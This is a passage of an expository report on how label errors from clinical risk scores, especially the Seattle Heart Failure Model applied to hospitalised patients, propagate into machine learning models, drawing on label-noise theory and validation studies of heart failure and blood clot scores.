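If one label in five is wrong, a model with a true error rate of 10% disagrees with 26% of the labels, and a model with a true error rate of 20% disagrees with 32%, so the better model still agrees with more of the labels. Developers need more data, though, because the number of examples the guarantee requires grows with 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the fraction of labels that are wrong. Compared with error-free labels, they need about 2.8 times as many examples when 20% of labels are wrong and 25 times as many when 40% are.

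### Errors that do not average out

Angluin and Laird's result depends on the labels being equally likely to be wrong for every patient. If the error rate η(*x*) instead varies with the patient's inputs *x*, a wrong prediction for patients with those inputs adds 1 − 2η(*x*) to the expected disagreement with the labels. Where 40% of labels are wrong, it adds only 0.2, so training penalizes it only weakly. Where more than half are wrong, the added disagreement is negative, and the model that best matches the labels is wrong about those patients.

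The cohort of 1,000 is an extreme case. If the developers want to find patients with a true risk above 30%, every patient in it should be labeled 1. The score labels all 500 patients in the lower-score group 0, so η(*x*) is 1 for half of the cohort. Adding more patients like them would only add more wrong labels.

Diochnos also presents a theorem by Kearns and Li about an adversary who can corrupt training examples at will. No algorithm can guarantee an error rate below ε once the share of corrupted examples reaches ε/(1 + ε), which is about 9% for an error rate of 10%. In the proof, the adversary concentrates the false labels on one uncommon kind of example until half the labels for that kind are wrong. The data then look the same whichever label is right. A risk score that fails for one kind of patient also concentrates its errors, although nobody corrupts the score on purpose.

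#### Evidence from medical images

Vorontsov and Kadoury (2021), in *Label noise in segmentation networks*, deliberately altered the outlines that experts had drawn around brain tumours on MRI scans. Networks trained on the altered outlines still performed fairly well when the errors were unbiased, but they were sensitive to biased errors.

Islam, Ruijsink and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training*, found a similar contrast in 500 heart ultrasound images. Random errors, which could affect any part of the heart, made little difference. Systematic errors, such as labels that consistently shrank the outlines or merged the heart muscle with the chamber inside it, did more damage. Even so, a standard network performed well with moderate levels of systematic error in up to half of the training images.

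This tolerance is less reassuring for score labels. When half of the images had wrong labels, the network could still learn what a correct outline looked like from the other half. If a score underestimates risk in every hospitalised patient, none of those patients has a correct label for the model to learn from.

The researchers also tried to repair the labels during training by replacing suspicious ones with the network's own predictions. They measured the result with the Dice score, which is 1 when two outlines overlap perfectly and 0 when they do not overlap. For outlines that were consistently too small, the repair raised the score from 0.52 to 0.87 when one label in eight was wrong. When half of the labels were wrong, the score after repair was only 0.54. The network's own predictions become less reliable as a shared error becomes more common.

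#### Errors tied to a group or a setting

Systematic errors often affect some groups more than others. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) gives the example of an algorithm that predicts patients' future healthcare spending as a proxy for their needs. White patients spend more on average than equally sick Black patients, so the algorithm can underestimate the needs of Black patients.

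Whether a model reproduces such an error depends partly on its inputs. Suppose two hospitals of the same size have patients with the same true risks, but the score is 10 points too high in one and 10 points too low in the other. A model whose inputs reveal the hospital will learn both errors. Without that information, it will predict the average, which is correct here. The same source cites research in which removing selected inputs improved predictions of the true label. But if all the patients are inpatients and the score is too low for all of them, no opposite error cancels it.

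Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied a mismatch between the data a teacher model learned from and the data it labels for a student model. The data in their analysis has a majority group and a minority group. If the minority makes up the same share of both datasets, the student always beats its teacher once it has enough labels. If the shares differ, the advantage tends to shrink with the square of the difference, and the student can fail to beat its teacher even with unlimited labels. Experiments with image classifiers supported this result.

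Applying a score built on outpatients to inpatients creates this kind of mismatch, possibly a more severe one. Liu and colleagues assume that the same features determine the outcome in the same way in both groups. That may not hold in heart failure, where two patients with identical SHFM inputs may have different risks if only one of them is in hospital. *Trust Functions* (2026) also cites evidence that errors in a teacher's labels do much more damage when the data change, especially when the teacher is confident in those labels.

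#### Why agreement with the score limits improvement

Yao and colleagues prove that if a student's predictions are close to its teacher's, its calibration error must be close to the teacher's too. For a yes-or-no outcome, their bound means that the two errors can differ by at most √(1 − e^(−*d*)), where *d* is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart the predictions are. The score in the cohort of 1,000 has an average calibration error of 17.5 percentage points. A student with a *d* of 0.001 must have an error within about 3.2 points of that, so at least 14.3 points.

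Yao and colleagues also prove that the student's advantage over its teacher cannot exceed a constant times √*d*. Training reduces *d*, so it also limits how much the student can improve. They tested the theory on language models, but the bounds apply to any pair of models that output probabilities. If a model trained on a risk score agrees closely with the score, that is therefore evidence against a large improvement over it.

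Poor agreement is not evidence of improvement either. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows why for squared error and a broad class of linear models. In the simplest case, the student inherits all of the teacher's error that it can represent with its inputs and filters out the rest. In one example, two sets of teachers have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other.

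The most worrying error in a risk score is underestimating everyone's risk by the same amount. It is also the easiest error for a model trained on the score to learn, because almost any model can represent a constant, whatever its inputs are.

Li and Cai also prove that developers can't generally tell from unlabelled data which part of the error they have. They construct two situations with the same inputs, teacher's labels and trained student, but different true labels. The student does worse than the teacher in one (a squared error of 4.25 against 3.25) and better in the other (8.25 against 11.25). Without true labels, no procedure for deciding whether the student has improved on the teacher can be right more than half the time in both situations. A developer who says a model has probably corrected the SHFM's errors therefore needs outcome data or a strong assumption about those errors.

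### When the inputs include the score's own ingredients

Defining features, the inputs that are also used to compute the label, cause a different problem. If a model has all of a score's inputs, S is a fixed function of X, and m(*x*) is the score itself. The model can then reach nearly perfect accuracy by learning a formula its developers already had.

Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler (2023), in *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling*, showed this with data from 620 patients in a surgical intensive care unit in Mannheim, Germany. Their main example was the liver part of SOFA, a scoring system for organ failure. The liver grade depends only on bilirubin, a substance that builds up in the blood when the liver is failing. It runs from 0, for a level of up to 1.2 mg/dl, to 4, for a level above 11.9 mg/dl.

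The researchers wanted a test that would find defining features without anyone having to know the formula. They used generalised additive models (GAMs), which learn a separate curve for each input and add the curves together:

prediction = f₁(*x*₁) + f₂(*x*₂) + …

Each curve shows how one input affects the prediction, and a flat curve at zero means that the input contributes nothing. The test has two steps:

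1. Fit GAMs to different combinations of inputs that correlate strongly with the label, and find the simplest one with the best fit. If its fit is close to 100%, its inputs may be defining features.
2. Add the other inputs to that model. If their curves become flat, the first set really does define the label.

The second step separates defining features from inputs that are merely good predictors. Other inputs can still explain some of the label after a good predictor is accounted for, but not after a defining feature is.

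For the liver grade, bilirubin alone gave a fit of 100%. Without it, a GAM with four other measurements reached only 26%, and all four curves contributed. When the researchers added bilirubin, those four curves flattened, and the bilirubin curve rose in steps at exactly the thresholds in the SOFA definition. They repeated the test on two more complicated labels.

| Label | Defining features found | Fit without them | Fit with them |
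|---|---|---|---|
| Liver SOFA | Bilirubin | 26% | 100% |
| Kidney SOFA | Creatinine and urine output | 25% | 95% |
| Sepsis-3 | Suspected infection | 6% | 98% |

The kidney grade is the higher of two grades, one for creatinine and one for urine output. A sum of curves can't reproduce this exactly, but the test still found both inputs. Sepsis-3, the standard definition of sepsis, requires a suspected or confirmed infection and a SOFA score of at least 2, but the test found only infection. In this intensive care unit, only 522 of 28,122 observations with infection fell below the SOFA threshold. The test can therefore miss an input that is part of the definition if that input hardly varies among the relevant patients.

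#### What happens when a defining feature is missing

The researchers then trained a neural network on all 43 measurements in the dataset, and it predicted the liver grade with 97% accuracy on the test data. A GAM using only bilirubin could reproduce 99% of the variation in the network's predictions, so the test also works on a finished model, without access to its training data or internal parameters.

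Next, they took bilirubin away at test time by giving every patient the average value. The network then predicted a grade of 0 in 99.7% of cases, and its accuracy fell to 76.3%. Always answering 0 would have done just as well, because about 76% of the correct grades were 0. Another network, trained without bilirubin, also scored 76%. The first network had 42 other measurements available, but it had learned to depend on bilirubin, which determined the grade.

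Hagmann and colleagues distinguish this problem from two more familiar faults. In data leakage, a model gets information it should not have, such as a measurement from the future. In shortcut learning, it relies on a coincidental pattern, such as a hospital's marking on an X-ray. Doctors may legitimately use bilirubin to judge the liver, so its use fits neither description. The problem is that bilirubin is used both to make the label and to predict it.

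The practice is common in sepsis research. In *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning*, a 2021 review, Moor and colleagues warn that a model trained this way might only repeat the guidelines that define sepsis, without finding patterns that would allow earlier diagnosis. According to *False perfection in machine prediction* (2021), 21 of the 22 studies in an overview of sepsis prediction took their labels from such rules.

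#### Defining features in risk scores

Including all of a risk score's inputs in a model trained on that score can also hide the value of other predictors. Suppose developers train a model on all of the SHFM's inputs plus NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain that the SHFM doesn't use. The SHFM's inputs already determine the label, so NT-proBNP can't improve the fit. With enough data its weight goes to zero, even if it predicts death very well. The developers might wrongly conclude that it doesn't help predict death.

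If the model has only some of the SHFM's inputs, it may give NT-proBNP some weight, but only because NT-proBNP helps predict the missing inputs. A marker that predicts death for reasons unrelated to the SHFM would still get no weight.

Hagmann and colleagues suggest keeping the measurements that define the label out of the inputs. Alternatively, developers could train a model to forecast future measurements and then apply the definition to the forecasts. In *Leveraging Implicit Expert Knowledge for Non-Circular Machine Learning in Sepsis Prediction* (2019), Schamoni and colleagues instead had clinicians judge which patients had sepsis. Moor and colleagues note in their review that the clinicians agreed closely with one another but gave only one label a day, while automated rules typically give one an hour.

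Leaving a risk score's inputs out of a model makes the model's agreement with the score more informative, because the model has to predict the score from other data. But the model still inherits the score's error. The voice test in the cohort of 1,000 uses none of the score's inputs, yet when trained on the score it predicts 300 deaths instead of 475.

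## How outpatient scores perform in hospitalised patients

The cohort of 1,000 inpatients was imaginary, but researchers have found errors of a similar size in real hospitals. The largest test of the SHFM on hospital patients comes from Sweden. The model ranked the Swedish patients well by risk overall, but among those in hospital, more than twice as many died within a year as it predicted.

### Clinic and hospital patients in Sweden

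*Validation of the Seattle Heart Failure Model* (Yang, Lund and colleagues, 2019) applied the SHFM to 35,140 people who joined the Swedish Heart Failure Registry between 2000 and 2015. Doctors enrolled 40% of them in hospital and the rest in clinics. The AUC was 0.791 for death within one year and 0.796 within five, compared with 0.729 in the original cohorts. It hardly varied with ejection fraction, even though the SHFM's developers had worked mainly with patients who had a low ejection fraction. Judging by the AUC alone, the model seems to perform better in Swedish patients than in the original cohorts.

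The survival figures are less reassuring.

| Patients | Period | Predicted survival | Actual survival | O/E ratio for deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 1 year | 93.5% | 92.3% | 1.2 |
| Clinic | 5 years | 70.7% | 65.7% | 1.2 |
| Hospital | 1 year | 89.4% | 77.3% | 2.1 |
| Hospital | 5 years | 58.7% | 41.9% | 1.4 |
| All | 1 year | 91.8% | 86.2% | 1.7 |
| All | 5 years | 65.6% | 55.4% | 1.3 |

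The SHFM gave hospital patients a higher average one-year risk than clinic patients, 10.6% against 6.5%. But the hospital patients' actual mortality was about three times as high (22.7% against 7.7%), so the score captured only part of the difference. In a Cox model, enrolment in hospital had a hazard ratio of 1.48, slightly higher than the 1.41 for moving up one NYHA class.

The comparison with clinic patients is strong because both groups lived in the same country and joined the same registry, and the researchers used the same formula for both. An outdated baseline or some peculiarity of Swedish care should have distorted the predictions for clinic patients too, but their O/E ratio was only 1.2. Predicting over five years, rather than the three the SHFM's developers had in mind, should also have affected both groups, but the five-year predictions were 5 percentage points too optimistic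 for clinic patients and 17 points too optimistic for hospital patients.

The combined results are harder to interpret, because the O/E ratio of 1.7 at one year is not accurate for either group. The overall AUC may also overstate how well the model ranks patients within each group. Some of it comes from ranking hospital patients above clinic patients, which is probably easier than ranking two patients on the same ward. Yang and colleagues published the study as a conference abstract, without reporting a separate AUC for hospital patients or saying how they handled missing data.

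### Older patients after discharge in Valencia

In *Validity of the Seattle Heart Failure Model after heart failure hospitalization*, Li, Marcus and colleagues (2019) studied 2,242 consecutive patients who left a Spanish teaching hospital after treatment for acute heart failure between 2004 and 2014. The patients' mean age was 73. The researchers calculated each patient's SHFM score from measurements taken at discharge and followed the patients for up to five years.

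The one-year AUC was 0.704, close to the original figure. Unlike in Sweden, it varied with ejection fraction, from 0.789 in patients at 40% or below to only 0.666 in the larger group above 40%. Survival was lower than predicted throughout the five years, by a similar amount in both groups. Some doctors may have recorded too mild an NYHA class at discharge, but moving everyone in classes I and II up by one class narrowed the gap without closing it.

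Calibration differed greatly between age groups, which the average does not show. The SHFM was well calibrated in the 443 patients under 65. To measure the error in patients aged 65 and over, the researchers combined their data with the original SHFM cohorts and fitted Cox models that adjusted for each patient's score. A hazard ratio of 1 would mean that patients who had just left hospital died at the same rate as outpatients with the same score.

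| Age | Hazard ratio for recent discharge | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 0.95 | 0.79 to 1.16 |
| 65 to 69 | 1.34 | 1.09 to 1.63 |
| 70 to 74 | 1.41 | 1.19 to 1.66 |
| 75 to 79 | 1.63 | 1.42 to 1.88 |
| 80 and over | 2.36 | 2.11 to 2.64 |

The excess also shrank over time. Among the older patients, the hazard ratio was 2.0 in the first six months after discharge, 1.73 in the next six and 1.63 in the six after that. Beyond 18 months, the difference was not statistically significant.

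These patients all came from one hospital, so the exact ratios may not apply elsewhere, but the direction agrees with the Swedish result. Wayne Levy, who led the development of the SHFM, co-authored both studies, so neither came from a rival group.

### What the error does to a label

The voice study labelled patients 1 if the SHFM put their five-year risk of death above 50%, and 0 otherwise. In the Swedish hospital group, the average five-year mortality predicted by the SHFM was 41.3%, but actual mortality was 58.1%. A typical patient in that group would therefore be labelled 0 when the correct label was 1.

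To see which patients would get the wrong label, it helps to convert survival into cumulative hazard, the total death rate built up over the period. It equals −ln(survival). For the hospital group, the ratio of the actual to the predicted cumulative hazard was

ln(0.419) / ln(0.587) ≈ 1.63

If this ratio held for every patient, each patient's true chance of surviving five years would be the predicted chance raised to the power 1.63. In the table, the correct label is 1 if the true risk is above 50%.

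| Five-year risk according to the SHFM | True risk if the ratio is 1.63 | Score label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 31% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 44% | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 57% | 0 | 1 |
| 45% | 62% | 0 | 1 |
| 55% | 73% | 1 | 1 |

The true risk passes 50% when the score is about 35%, because 0.5^(1/1.63) is roughly 0.65. Everyone with a score between 35% and 50% would be wrongly labelled lower-risk. Of 100 patients with a score of 40%, about 57 would die within five years, but the model would learn to treat all 100 as lower-risk.

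The ratio of 1.63 is calculated from group averages, so it slightly understates the problem. If patients' scores vary widely, a common ratio has to be higher to produce the same average survival. For example, if half the patients had a predicted risk of 20% and half had 62.6%, the ratio would have to be about 1.8, and the wrong labels would start at a score of 32%.

#### Why one ratio is too simple

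In the Valencia results, the ratio varies with age. If the hazard ratios for each age group held for the full five years, wrong labels would start at a score of about 40% for patients aged 65 to 69, but at 25% for those aged 80 and over. Patients under 65 would have few wrong labels of this kind. Applying the Swedish ratio to every patient would create new errors, since a 60-year-old with an accurate score of 40% would move up to 57% and wrongly get a label of 1.

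A model whose inputs reveal a patient's age could therefore learn to underestimate risk in the oldest patients while estimating it correctly in younger ones.

The hazard ratios did not last for five years in Valencia, so the length of the prediction matters too. The SHFM assumes a constant death rate. Its baseline survival is e^(−0.0405*t*), with *t* in years. Under that assumption, the cumulative hazard ratio is just the average of the ratios over the period. For the older Valencia patients over one year, this gives

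(2.0 + 1.73) / 2 ≈ 1.87

Over five years, if the excess disappeared completely after 18 months, it gives

(0.5 × 2.0 + 0.5 × 1.73 + 0.5 × 1.63 + 3.5 × 1) / 5 ≈ 1.24

With a ratio of 1.24, the wrong five-year labels would start at a score of about 43%, so they would cover a much narrower range of scores than with the Swedish figures. In Sweden, the excess mortality seems to have lasted longer. Among hospital patients who survived the first year, about 54% were still alive at five years, compared with the 66% implied by the predictions. The ratio of observed to predicted cumulative hazard was about 2.3 in the first year and 1.5 over the next four. In both countries, then, a predicted one-year risk would be proportionally further off than a five-year risk.

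### The SHFM in other groups of patients

Other studies of the SHFM found smaller errors, and one found an error in the opposite direction.

Kalogeropoulos, Georgiopoulou and colleagues (2009), in *Utility of the Seattle Heart Failure Model*, tested the model on 445 people with advanced heart failure referred for a heart transplant. They were much younger than the Valencia patients, with a mean age of 52, but their hearts were very weak, with a mean ejection fraction of 18%. The model moderately underestimated their risk, predicting events in 9.2% of patients within one year and 22.8% within three, while the actual figures were 11.0% and 27.9%.

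Some of that gap arises because the researchers counted urgent transplants and mechanical heart pumps as events, as well as deaths. The SHFM did better when they counted deaths alone. It also underestimated risk more in Black patients and in people with implanted devices such as defibrillators. A model trained on SHFM labels could therefore be less accurate for Black patients even if its overall calibration looked acceptable.

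*Performance of Prognostic Risk Scores in Elderly Chinese Patients with Heart Failure* (2021) covers 675 Beijing Hospital patients aged 70 or over, half of whom were at least 80. The SHFM predicted a median one-year risk of death of 8.0%, and 10.5% died. This gap is much smaller than the Valencia results would suggest for such old patients, and the researchers judged the calibration good.

That judgement warrants caution. Only 74 patients died within the year, so a statistical test could easily have missed a moderate error. The study enrolled patients at outpatient visits after discharge, which excluded anyone who died before a first visit. It also excluded 112 people with cancer and 133 who were lost to follow-up. On the other hand, a median prediction is usually lower than the mean, so the comparison may exaggerate the underestimate. In patients aged 80 and over, the AUC fell to 0.65.

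#### A hospital where the SHFM overestimated risk

The SHFM's best result in hospitalised patients comes from Japan. Nakayama, Osaki and Shimokawa (*Validation of Mortality Risk Stratification Models for Cardiovascular Disease*, 2011) applied it to 2,472 patients admitted to a university cardiology department in Sendai. Predicted one-year survival was 93.2% and actual survival was 94.7%, so the model slightly overestimated risk. It also ranked patients by risk of dying in hospital better than two scores built on hospital patients, although only 27 patients died in hospital.

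Most of these patients were not very ill. Six in ten were in NYHA class I, meaning ordinary activity caused no symptoms, and their mean ejection fraction was a normal 60%. Many had been admitted for angina or an irregular heartbeat rather than heart failure. The study shows that admission to hospital does not by itself make the SHFM underestimate risk, but it is weak evidence about people admitted because their heart failure has suddenly got worse.

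A score's accuracy may also depend on the country. Nagai, Sundaram and colleagues (2018), in *Validation of U.S. Mortality Prediction Models for Hospitalised Heart Failure*, tested five American scores, all developed in hospital patients, on 894 British and 3,158 Japanese hospital patients. Calibration was fairly good in Britain, but the scores consistently overestimated mortality in Japan, where 9.5% of patients died within 180 days, compared with 20.7% in Britain. A score that underestimates risk in hospital patients elsewhere might look accurate in Japan because the two errors cancel out.

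The table compares these one-year results with those for the American outpatients in *Use of Risk Models to Predict Death in the Next Year*.

| Patients | Predicted | Actual | O/E ratio | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American outpatients | 9.7% | 15.9% | 1.6 | 0.66 |
| Referred for transplant (deaths, transplants and pumps) | 9.2% | 11.0% | 1.2 | above 0.7 |
| Beijing, aged 70 and over | 8.0% (median) | 10.5% | 1.3 | 0.73 |
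| Sendai, cardiology inpatients | 6.8% | 5.3% | 0.8 | 0.78 |

The American outpatients had a higher O/E ratio than some of the patients who had been in hospital. Whether patients were treated in a clinic or a hospital is therefore only a rough guide to the size of the error. The Swedish study is more informative on this point because it compared the two settings within one registry.

Missing data may account for some of the variation. In the Intermountain registry, a hospital-based collection of 4,077 American heart failure patients, the SHFM had an AUC of 0.70 at one year and 0.66 at five. But Nakayama and colleagues point out that the researchers had to estimate NYHA class for 72% of the patients and uric acid level for 66%. These AUCs therefore show how the SHFM performs when many of its inputs are estimated.

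#### Deaths among patients with low scores

In the study of American outpatients, the SHFM assigned a risk above 50% to only 8 of the 1,661 people who died within a year. It also assigned a risk above 50% to 5 people who survived.

If a developer had turned these one-year risks into labels with a threshold of 50%, only 13 of the 10,930 patients would have had a label of 1. A model that gave every patient a 0 would match 99.9% of the labels but miss all 1,661 deaths. A model that reproduced every label correctly would still miss 1,653 of them.

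This is partly a problem with the threshold. When about 16% of patients die, even a perfectly calibrated score may give few patients a predicted risk above 50%. Most deaths can also occur among patients with low predicted risks because there are so many such patients. The SHFM predicted a risk below 15% for 8,496 patients, and 997 of them died. That is about 12% of the group, which is consistent with a predicted risk below 15%, but it is 60% of all deaths.

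### MAGGIC, another outpatient score

MAGGIC is the main alternative to the SHFM for long-term predictions. Its 13 inputs are easier to collect, and researchers still apply it to hospitalised patients. *Determinants and Prognostic Value of Persistent Congestion*, a 2026 study, used it to measure the baseline risk of patients admitted with acute heart failure.

The scores' errors do not follow a consistent pattern. MAGGIC overestimated one-year risk only slightly in the American outpatients. In Beijing, its median prediction was 17.5%, but 10.5% of patients died. Labelling the Beijing patients with MAGGIC instead of the SHFM would have roughly doubled their typical predicted risk, turning an underestimate into an overestimate.

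Khanam, Choi and colleagues (2018), in *Validation of the MAGGIC (Meta-Analysis Global Group in Chronic Heart Failure)*, reported better results for 4,572 Korean patients who had survived a hospital stay for acute heart failure. The AUC was 0.734, and predicted and actual one-year mortality agreed well across ten risk groups. However, the researchers also fitted a model with MAGGIC's inputs to their own data, which would largely guarantee good calibration for that model. Their paper does not make clear whether the reported calibration is for the original score or the refitted version.

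In a smaller Portuguese study, Egídio de Sousa, Pedroso and colleagues (*Palliative Care in Heart Failure*, 2021) followed 116 patients after they left a specialised heart failure unit. They sorted the patients into six risk groups and found a median three-year mortality of 33.5%, against an expected 29.5%. The difference was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a substantial error.

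MAGGIC did worse in 615 people whose dilated cardiomyopathy (an enlarged, weakened heart) was not caused by blocked arteries. In *Development and validation of a nomogram to predict the risk of death*, its predicted one-year risk of death averaged 16.7% for those who died and 11.5% for those who survived. The average across both groups was therefore 12.4%, but 17.1% died, an O/E ratio of about 1.4. A score built on a wide range of patients can still be quite inaccurate in a particular group.

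### Tests of many heart failure scores

A research group at Tufts Medical Center in Boston has tested many heart failure scores on data from clinical trials, and the results suggest that building a score on hospital patients is not enough to avoid these problems.

*Regional Validation and Recalibration of Clinical Predictive Models* tested three North American scores for hospital patients in an international trial of 4,133 people admitted with acute heart failure. One score predicted that 19.8% would die within 60 days, but only 7.1% did. Another predicted one-year mortality of 22.7%, below the actual 26.7%, and the error was larger in South America, where it predicted 19.7% and the actual rate was 28.8%. The third, GWTG-HF, had an AUC of 0.54 in South America, barely better than chance.

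In a later, wider search, *Performance of Heart Failure Clinical Prediction Models* (Upshaw, Nelson and colleagues, 2021), the group screened 135 models and found 24 whose inputs and outcomes matched the data from at least one of eight trials. The SHFM was not among the 24. They tested 14 inpatient models on the same trial of hospital patients and ran 28 tests of 10 outpatient models on trials of outpatients.

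To interpret a fall in AUC, the researchers calculated the AUC each model would have had in the trial if its predictions had been perfectly valid there. Even such a model ranks patients less well when they are similar, so this benchmark separates the effect of case mix (the distribution of patient characteristics) from faults in the model.

They also calculated net benefit, which rises when a model selects patients who go on to have the event and falls when it selects patients who do not. By this measure, a model is harmful if doctors would do better by treating everyone or no one than by using it. Net benefit depends on the level of risk at which doctors decide to treat.

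| Result | Inpatient models | Outpatient models |
|---|---|---|
| Median AUC in the original patients | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Median AUC in the trials | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Median AUC if the predictions were perfectly valid | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Median calibration error, as a share of the event rate | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful when doctors act at half the event rate | 29% | 64% |
| Harmful when doctors act at the event rate | 29% | 4% |
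| Harmful when doctors act at twice the event rate | 57% | 43% |

For the inpatient models, most of the fall in AUC came from case mix, since trial patients resemble one another more than patients in general do. The relationships between the inputs and death seem to have changed fairly little. The predicted risks were poorly calibrated, but changing only their overall level removed a median of 81% of the calibration error. For the outpatient models, the same change removed only 23%, so much of their calibration error had other causes.

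In the Swedish results, the SHFM underestimated hospital patients' one-year mortality by 12.1 percentage points, which is 53% of their actual mortality. The median calibration error in the Tufts study was similar, at 50%, even though the researchers had matched the care setting. The SHFM's error is therefore not unusual for a heart failure score in new patients. Developers who choose a different score, even one developed in hospital patients, still need evidence that its predicted risks are accurate for their own patients.

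### Scores for blood clots

The SHFM usually kept its ranking ability when researchers applied it to hospital patients. Two outpatient scores for blood clots lost most of theirs.

The Khorana score uses tumour type, blood counts and body mass index to estimate the risk of a blood clot in people with cancer. Doctors use it to decide who should take preventive blood thinners, which can cause bleeding. In *Risk assessment of thromboembolic events in hospitalized cancer patients*, Nichetti, Ligorio and colleagues (2021) note that the score was designed for outpatients. They tested it on 535 people who spent at least two nights in a cancer hospital in Milan.

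| Khorana score | Patients | Clots in hospital or within 45 days of discharge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 153 | 7 (4.6%) |
| 1 | 154 | 9 (5.8%) |
| 2 | 140 | 8 (5.7%) |
| 3 or more | 88 | 5 (5.7%) |

The clot rate was almost the same at every score, and these counts imply an AUC of about 0.52. The researchers still reported that the study met its main goal, because 95.4% of patients with a score of 0 had no clot. But 94.6% of all patients had no clot, so a score of 0 did little to help doctors rule one out.

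The study recorded only 29 clots, too few to rule out a real difference between the groups. About a tenth of the patients received preventive heparin, all of them with scores above 0, so the drug may also have hidden a difference by preventing some clots in higher-scoring patients. Even so, a model trained to predict the Khorana score in this hospital would have learned a score that had almost no relation to who got a clot.

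Some clot scores, including Padua and IMPROVE, were developed in hospital patients, but their results also vary. *A comprehensive review of venous thromboembolism risk assessment models* (Alfehaid, Alsuhebany and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Padua score failed to predict clots in patients with sepsis, and that a version of IMPROVE reached an AUC of only 0.66 in an independent test.

The Wells score instead estimates how likely it is that a patient already has a deep vein thrombosis, a clot usually in the leg, so that doctors can decide whom to scan. *Performance of Wells Score for Deep Vein Thrombosis in the Inpatient Setting* (Silveira, Ip and colleagues, 2015) collected the scores of 1,135 hospital patients as doctors ordered their ultrasound scans. The scans showed who had a clot in the larger veins of the leg. The table compares the results with rates from earlier studies, as given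 in MDedge's *Wells score not effective at inpatient DVT detection*.

| Wells category | Clot rate in earlier studies | Clot rate in hospital patients |
|---|---|---|
| Low probability | 3.0% | 5.9% (8 of 135) |
| Moderate probability | 16.6% | 9.5% (48 of 506) |
| High probability | 74.6% | 16.4% (81 of 494) |

The Wells score had an AUC of 0.60. Patients in the low-probability category had clots at nearly twice the earlier rate, so that category was less safe than doctors would expect. In the other two categories, the earlier rates overestimated the risk. Based on the earlier rates, about 457 of the patients would have had a clot, but only 137 did, an observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio of 0.3. Illnesses and physical signs that are common on a ward tend to raise the Wells score, so few inpatients fall into the lowest category.

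A developer who used "high probability" as a label for these patients would have marked 494 of them as positive, although 413 of those had no clot. The developer would also have marked 56 patients who had a clot as negative.

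## Why the same score means a different risk in hospital

Hospital patients can differ from outpatients in two relevant ways. They may have higher scores, while a score of 20% still means that one patient in five will die. Labels computed from the score are then still correct, and machine learning researchers call this difference in case mix "covariate shift". Alternatively, the link between score and risk may change, so that a score of 20% means that one patient in three will die. Researchers call this "concept shift", and it makes the labels wrong.

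### Case mix and a changed link

A hypothetical score gives every patient a one-year risk of either 10% or 40% and is accurate in a clinic. The table compares 100 clinic patients with 100 patients on each of two wards.

| | Patients scored 10% | Patients scored 40% | Predicted deaths | Actual deaths | O/E ratio | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 80, of whom 8 die | 20, of whom 8 die | 16 | 16 | 1.0 | 0.68 |
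| Ward A (different case mix) | 10, of whom 1 dies | 90, of whom 36 die | 37 | 37 | 1.0 | 0.56 |
| Ward B (changed link) | 80, of whom 16 die | 20, of whom 12 die | 16 | 28 | 1.75 | 0.66 |

The patients on ward A are much sicker, but their scores are also higher, and the predicted number of deaths is right. The AUC falls only because nearly everyone has the same score, so there is little to rank. On ward B, the scores are the same as in the clinic, but more patients die at each score, and the AUC barely changes. A developer who looked only at the AUC would reject the score on ward A, where every label is correct, and keep it on ward B, where every label is 10 or 20 points too low.

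In practice, hospital patients usually differ in both case mix and the link between score and risk. The SHFM predicted higher risks for the Swedish hospital patients than for the clinic patients, which reflects case mix, but far more of them died than it predicted. In Valencia, Li and colleagues separated the two effects by adjusting for each patient's SHFM score, and the oldest patients still died at more than twice the rate of outpatients with the same score. This is direct evidence that the link changed, but it doesn't show why.

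### Who took part in the original trial

One possible cause is the way trials select patients. The American College of Cardiology's *Prospective Randomized Amlodipine Survival Evaluation-1* (2010) lists the entry rules for PRAISE, the trial used to develop the SHFM. The trial required severe symptoms and an ejection fraction below 30%, and it excluded people with severe lung, kidney or liver disease, a past cardiac arrest, a recent heart attack or stroke, or a systolic blood pressure below 85 or above 159.

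It also excluded anyone who had received intravenous diuretics in the previous 24 hours or intravenous drugs to strengthen the heartbeat in the previous 72 hours. Intravenous diuretics are the standard treatment for acute decompensated heart failure, so most patients admitted with that condition would have had to improve before they could join.

The table sets the PRAISE participants beside the Valencia patients, whose figures date from the day they left hospital.

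| | PRAISE | Valencia |
|---|---|---|
| Mean age | 64.7 | 72.8 |
| Women | 24% | 50% |
| Mean ejection fraction | 21% | 50% |
| NYHA class III or IV | 100% | 17% |
| Taking a beta-blocker | None (excluded) | 65% |
| Taking an ACE inhibitor or similar drug | 100% | 67% |

Very few of the Valencia patients could have joined PRAISE. At most 17% had severe enough symptoms, and at most 22% had a low enough ejection fraction. Two-thirds were taking a beta-blocker, which the trial did not allow.

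The eight-year age gap is harder to explain, because the listed rules set no upper age limit. Severe lung and kidney disease become more common with age, so excluding people who have them would tend to leave a younger group. Doctors may also have been reluctant to refer their frailest patients, but Li and colleagues do not report a measure of frailty, so their comparison can't confirm this.

Cardiologists have long known about this selection. Lupón, de Antonio and colleagues (2014), in *Development of a Novel Heart Failure Risk Tool*, noted that the SHFM was built on data from patients carefully selected for a trial more than 20 years earlier. They instead built their own score from 864 consecutive patients at a Barcelona clinic. These patients were also outpatients, so the new score avoids trial selection but not the difference between clinic and hospital.

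#### Doesn't a score for very ill patients cover the hospital?

The SHFM might seem well suited to a hospital ward because the PRAISE participants were so ill. According to *The Seattle Heart Failure Model*, about 26% of them died within a year, compared with 22.7% of Swedish hospital patients. The Valencia results partly support this argument, since the SHFM was well calibrated in patients under 65, who were closest in age to the PRAISE participants.

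But the score only reflects the kinds of severity that its inputs measure. PRAISE participants had weak hearts and severe symptoms, and the SHFM has inputs for both. The SHFM predicted that only 10.6% of the Swedish hospital patients would die, so much of their risk must have come from factors it doesn't measure.

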